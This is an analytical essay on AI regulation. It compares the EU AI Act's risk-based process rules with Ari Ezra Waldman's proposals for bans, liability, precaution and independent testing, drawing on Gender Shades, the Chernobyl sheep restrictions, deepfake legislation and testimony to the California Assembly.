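The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices. High-risk systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring, must meet requirements before they go on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, most other uses face few new obligations, and separate rules apply to general-purpose models. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* reports that industry celebrated this risk-based approach and predicts that it will spread.

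Under the Act, the company that sells hiring software to the supermarket is the software's provider. It has to manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It then carries out a conformity assessment to show that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for hiring software, credit scoring and most other listed uses. Outside bodies take part in assessing some biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

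The requirements are partly substantive, because a system that is not accurate enough may not go on sale. But the provider initially decides what "appropriate" means, and it gains a presumption of conformity if it follows official European technical standards, which industry experts help to write. Edelman's account implies that companies are likely to shape the law at this point.

Providers can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and document their reasons. Software that profiles individuals cannot use this exemption, which should keep most tools that rank applicants within the rules. In this respect the Act is harder to avoid than New York's law, whose coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the score.

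The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These users include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what the user will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the regulator of the results. The supermarket would not have to complete an assessment for its hiring software.

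Article 5 prohibits social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans do not depend on any such file. If the supermarket used cameras to rate how cheerful its cashiers felt, no assessment could make the practice lawful. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Waldman's criticism of process therefore applies to the Act's rules for high-risk systems far more than to its bans.

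The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring software and similar uses. Even the original timetable would have allowed only four months of experience by December 2026, too little for studies like those in New York. The early evidence from firms is mostly about the market for advice. Two interviewees told Groves and colleagues that making clients "audit ready" let them help with laws such as the AI Act, and that wider consultancy paid better than the audits.

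### Federal bills in December 2026

Three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a process for evaluating models and let the government block those found dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most procedural because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is a substantive rule only if approval depends on the model's safety and not just on a complete file. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most substantive. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government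 evaluators inside AI companies, and their testing could be more independent than that of the auditors New York employers hire for themselves.

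## Bans, liability, precaution and independent testing: the rules Waldman prefers

Waldman proposed independent testing of automated systems in 2019. In 2024 and 2026 he argued to legislators for bans, limits on data collection and corporate responsibility, and in a 2026 essay he argued for precaution. He is firm about the direction the law should take, but he has worked out few of the details, and some of his proposals are in tension with each other.

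### Testing the system itself

In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman reverses the usual burden of proof by treating automated decision-making as "presumptively illegitimate" until someone shows that it serves more than innovation and efficiency. Lawmakers would set out the values that automated decisions must respect, such as equality, privacy and dignity. Independent experts would test systems against those values before and after deployment, and nobody should deploy a system that fails.

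He states that last rule without qualification but does not explain how it would work, including how large a disparity a system could have and still pass. A test for dignity would be harder to design than one for equality. He also writes that the tools for his approach are "in place now", yet ends by calling for research into how to examine decision-making code and how to structure and fund a regulator.

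His main example of a good test is Gender Shades, a study that the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin tone (darker or lighter). They then ran the photographs through three commercial products that classify faces by gender. The table shows the products' error rates as percentages.

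| Software | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall error rates hid large differences between groups. Microsoft's software misclassified 6% of all faces but more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Waldman concludes that the three products failed a substantive test and "could, therefore, be subject to regulation", a milder consequence than keeping them off the market.

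Waldman urges regulators to "audit the code", but Buolamwini and Gebru tested the software without seeing its code. They needed only its answers, so a regulator could run the same kind of test without relying on the maker's explanations or files. A 2019 follow-up study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini suggests that publishing the results had some effect. The three companies in the first study had released new versions, which cut the error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively. The three companies may have had other reasons to improve, but the contrast supports the idea that outside testing can change a product. It also supports making such tests compulsory, since the two companies left out of the first study lagged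 behind.

Gender Shades was unusually easy to run because Buolamwini and Gebru could treat each photograph as having a correct answer. Hiring software is harder to test because nobody knows the correct ranking of job applicants. Outsiders who tested the supermarket chain's software could compare how often it recommended men and women, but they could not check whether it had rejected people who would have done well, because the chain never hired those applicants.

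They would also need to know who belonged to which group. Without that data a test cannot compare groups, as the missing records in New York's audits showed. In *Testimony of Ari Ezra Waldman*, however, Waldman (2026) told a committee of the California State Assembly to reject the argument that companies need more personal data to make their systems fair. He called the argument a "smokescreen" for unregulated data collection, and asked why the people most exposed to surveillance would want to make it more accurate. A regulator could collect the data from volunteers, use it only for testing and keep it from the company. That would answer much of his objection, though he does not consider it in his testimony.

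Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that accuracy may also be the wrong goal. They are allies of Waldman, and cite his book *Industry Unbound* when they write that industry has turned data protection law into box-checking. In their view, a system that works equally well for every community can still help its owner manipulate or dominate people, so lawmakers should first ask whether some systems should exist. A face analysis product that passed Gender Shades would be fairer to darker-skinned women but also better at monitoring them.

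### Auditors on the company's payroll

Waldman wants regulators to hire their own computer scientists, sociologists and anthropologists for tests after release. He would also require technology companies to hire independent experts for tests before release. His models are the data protection officers that the GDPR requires many companies to appoint and the audit committees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires at American public companies.

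Both are compliance structures of the kind Waldman distrusts. The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but the company chooses the officer, who may be an employee. Waldman's interviews gave him reason to doubt how far such officers can defy their employers.

Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter, since it bars members of an audit committee from having any other tie to the company or taking any pay from it except for serving as directors. However, they oversee outside accountants who apply detailed public standards, and a federal board inspects the accountants' work. Comparable standards for Waldman's auditors would still have to be written.

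Since the company would choose its auditors, they would not be fully independent. Testing by the regulator's own experts offers some protection, because they could contradict an auditor who approved a bad system. But that is a real risk for auditors only if the regulator tests many systems, and New York's enforcement record is not encouraging. It would be simpler for the regulator to assign the auditor and charge the company a fee, though the essay does not propose this.

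### Sheep, fallout and precaution

Independent experts can also be wrong. Waldman's *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* examines what happened in Britain after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. In early May, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where sheep grazed. Ministers at first denied any risk to health. Then government tests found dangerous levels of caesium in lamb, and on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and North Wales, which it said would last three weeks.

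The estimate came from nuclear physicists, who relied on studies showing that alkaline clay locks caesium up and keeps it out of the grass. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Farmers warned that the plan ignored their soil and the way their sheep grazed, and that fencing in animals used to roaming would ruin the scientists' experiments. One complained that the scientists thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Caesium levels did not fall as predicted, the ban became indefinite, and the last restrictions ended in 2012, 26 years after they began.

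Waldman concludes that experts who reduce risk to numbers leave out whatever they cannot count. Because nobody can fully model the people and conditions that technologies will encounter, he wants technology policy to "err on the side of abundant precaution". He points to environmental policy, where regulators sometimes act against a serious danger before they have complete data. He does not turn this into a rule for AI, but one possible rule, inferred from his argument, would keep hiring software off the market until someone knew how it affected disabled applicants.

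The sheep ban supports part of Waldman's case. The physicists were confident because they relied on measurements from the wrong soil, and the farmers knew something relevant that the physicists had not measured. A test of hiring software on one company's applicants could mislead another company in the same way. But measurements of lamb led to the ban, and further measurements showed that three weeks was too short. Better data from Cumbrian soil would have improved the forecast, so the example supports testing under real conditions as much as it supports distrusting numbers.

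It is also unclear what precaution would have changed for the farmers, since a longer ban from the start would still have kept their sheep off the market. Waldman suggests only that accepting the uncertainty might have given them "a more predictable path forward". The meaning of precaution is clearer in his other case. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was about twice as powerful as scientists had predicted. Fallout reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died less than seven months later. A larger zone and an earlier warning could have protected them at little cost.

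Waldman presents both episodes as cautionary tales. They can show how expert forecasts go wrong, but estimating how often this happens would also require examples of forecasts that proved right and precautions that proved unnecessary. He states the precautionary principle strongly, but he calls the essay "an initial attempt" and says he does not have all the answers, so precaution is the least developed of his proposals.

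The essay is also in tension with Gender Shades, which reduces discrimination to a table of error rates. The two are compatible if error rates alone can justify rejecting a system but never approving one. This is an inference, but it fits Waldman's 2019 proposal to have sociologists and anthropologists examine systems alongside computer scientists.

### Bans and limits on data

Waldman's most specific ban applies to people who misuse AI rather than to companies that build it. In *Addressing Real Harm Caused by Deepfakes*, Waldman (2024) asked Congress to ban intentionally distributing photo-realistic, sexually explicit material that appears to show an identifiable person who has not consented. Victims can almost never remove such images once they circulate, so he thinks the law has to deter people from sharing them. He called civil penalties helpful and said criminal law "arguably has an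 important role to play", despite the risks of more criminalisation. In the hearing transcript, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), he described civil penalties as insufficient and supported making offenders pay their victims' legal costs.

Congress passed a similar ban in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request.

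However, a ban's scope depends on its definitions. At the same hearing, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, said that some state bills defined AI so broadly that they would cover a calculator or a refrigerator. Szabo supported narrower laws against deepfakes, so he was objecting to careless drafting rather than to bans. Waldman's wording avoids the problem because it describes the image and the lack of consent without mentioning AI.

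Even a clear ban needs people to enforce it. Representative Nick Langworthy told the House subcommittee that more than 99,000 internet addresses in the United States distributed known child sexual abuse material over three months in 2022 and 2023, and that police had investigated 782 of them.

In his California testimony, Waldman asked for limits on the data that companies' products may collect, and for an "aggressive government regulator" that would monitor companies continuously instead of filing away their impact assessments. He also wanted to hold companies accountable when their products harm some groups more than others, known as disparate impact. He was emphatic about these proposals but offered no draft rules. He also dismissed small fines and opt-outs, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His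 example was PlayOn, which sells tickets to school sports events. The state's privacy regulator had fined it about $1 million and made it offer an opt-out, and he expected very little to change.

Another witness described how a company can get around a substantive rule. Josh Black, an Amazon warehouse worker and union organiser, cited a California law that forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Amazon says it does not rely on quotas in the state. But Black said that workers' scanners alert managers to long gaps between scans, and that many workers delay or skip breaks to avoid a visit from a manager. If that is right, Amazon's monitoring has the same effect as a quota. Black was in a dispute with Amazon at the time, so the account needs corroboration.

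Assemblymember Chris Ward had faced a similar problem when drafting limits on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set each customer's price. Such a law has to allow ordinary discounts and loyalty programmes without giving companies a way round it. Deirdre Mulligan, who had earlier studied chief privacy officers with Bamberger, told the Assembly committee that legislators worry too much about narrow definitions. She pointed to the FTC's broad power over unfair and deceptive practices, which can adapt as technology changes. A company cannot escape a broad standard just by renaming a practice. But Edelman showed how employers filled a vague standard with procedures, so broad standards also carry a risk.

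### Liability without prior paperwork

Waldman told the California committee that companies should be responsible for what they do with people's data even if those people do not understand it. He compared people who do not understand to his first-year law students, who should have done the reading but often have not. He did not say whether a company should pay only when it is at fault, who could sue, or for which harms.

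The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which he did not mention, settles those questions for some harms. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

If an app tells a diabetic to take too much insulin and the patient ends up in hospital, the patient has to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, so an impact assessment showing reasonable care is no defence. The Directive requires no paperwork before the sale. Separate EU rules on medical devices require an outside body to assess an app like this, but passing does not free the manufacturer from liability if the app is defective.

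Documents still matter once a case begins. When a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Selbst similarly hopes that a company's records could help its opponents. But a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and good records make this easier to prove.

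A company's records matter more where liability depends on whether it took reasonable care, as in American negligence law. As an example of the records this can encourage, Black told the Assembly committee that Amazon workers click through safety training without reading it because their scanners are timing them, and that managers then have digital proof that the workers completed it.

The Directive would not help the woman the supermarket's software rejected. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone. Liability also comes after the harm, which is why Waldman himself wanted stronger deterrence against sexual deepfakes. Companies will take more care only if they expect claims to succeed and to cost more than prevention.

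### Enforcement and the choice of tools

Enforcing substantive rules requires evidence of what happened, and some of it comes from the kinds of records that Waldman distrusts. California and Illinois forbid the use of automated licence-plate cameras for immigration enforcement. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the news site 404 Media, told the Assembly committee that police in other states had nevertheless searched cameras in both states for that purpose, through a network run by the company Flock. Police departments that owned the cameras did not know about the searches. Koebler found them in public records, including logs in which officers had entered a reason for each search.

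Routine record-keeping showed that the bans had failed. After the reports appeared, the FBI advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, and Koebler said that many log entries now read simply "investigation". This is the decline into empty paperwork that Waldman predicts. The logs were useful while officers filled them in honestly and journalists could read them.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, compares the available tools in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that when lawmakers treat AI's harms as risks to manage, they tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, rather than ask whether anyone should use it. Risk regulation is also poorly suited to harms that are hard to quantify, can make political choices look technical, and is not usually designed to compensate injured people. Waldman cites her work when he argues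 against reducing risk to numbers.

Bans address the first of these weaknesses, and liability addresses the last. One can infer from Kaminski's argument that Waldman's independent tests are still a form of risk regulation, because the maker of a system that fails can repair it and try again. This approach suits hiring software, where a less discriminatory version may exist, but not software for making sexual deepfakes, which does more damage the better it works.
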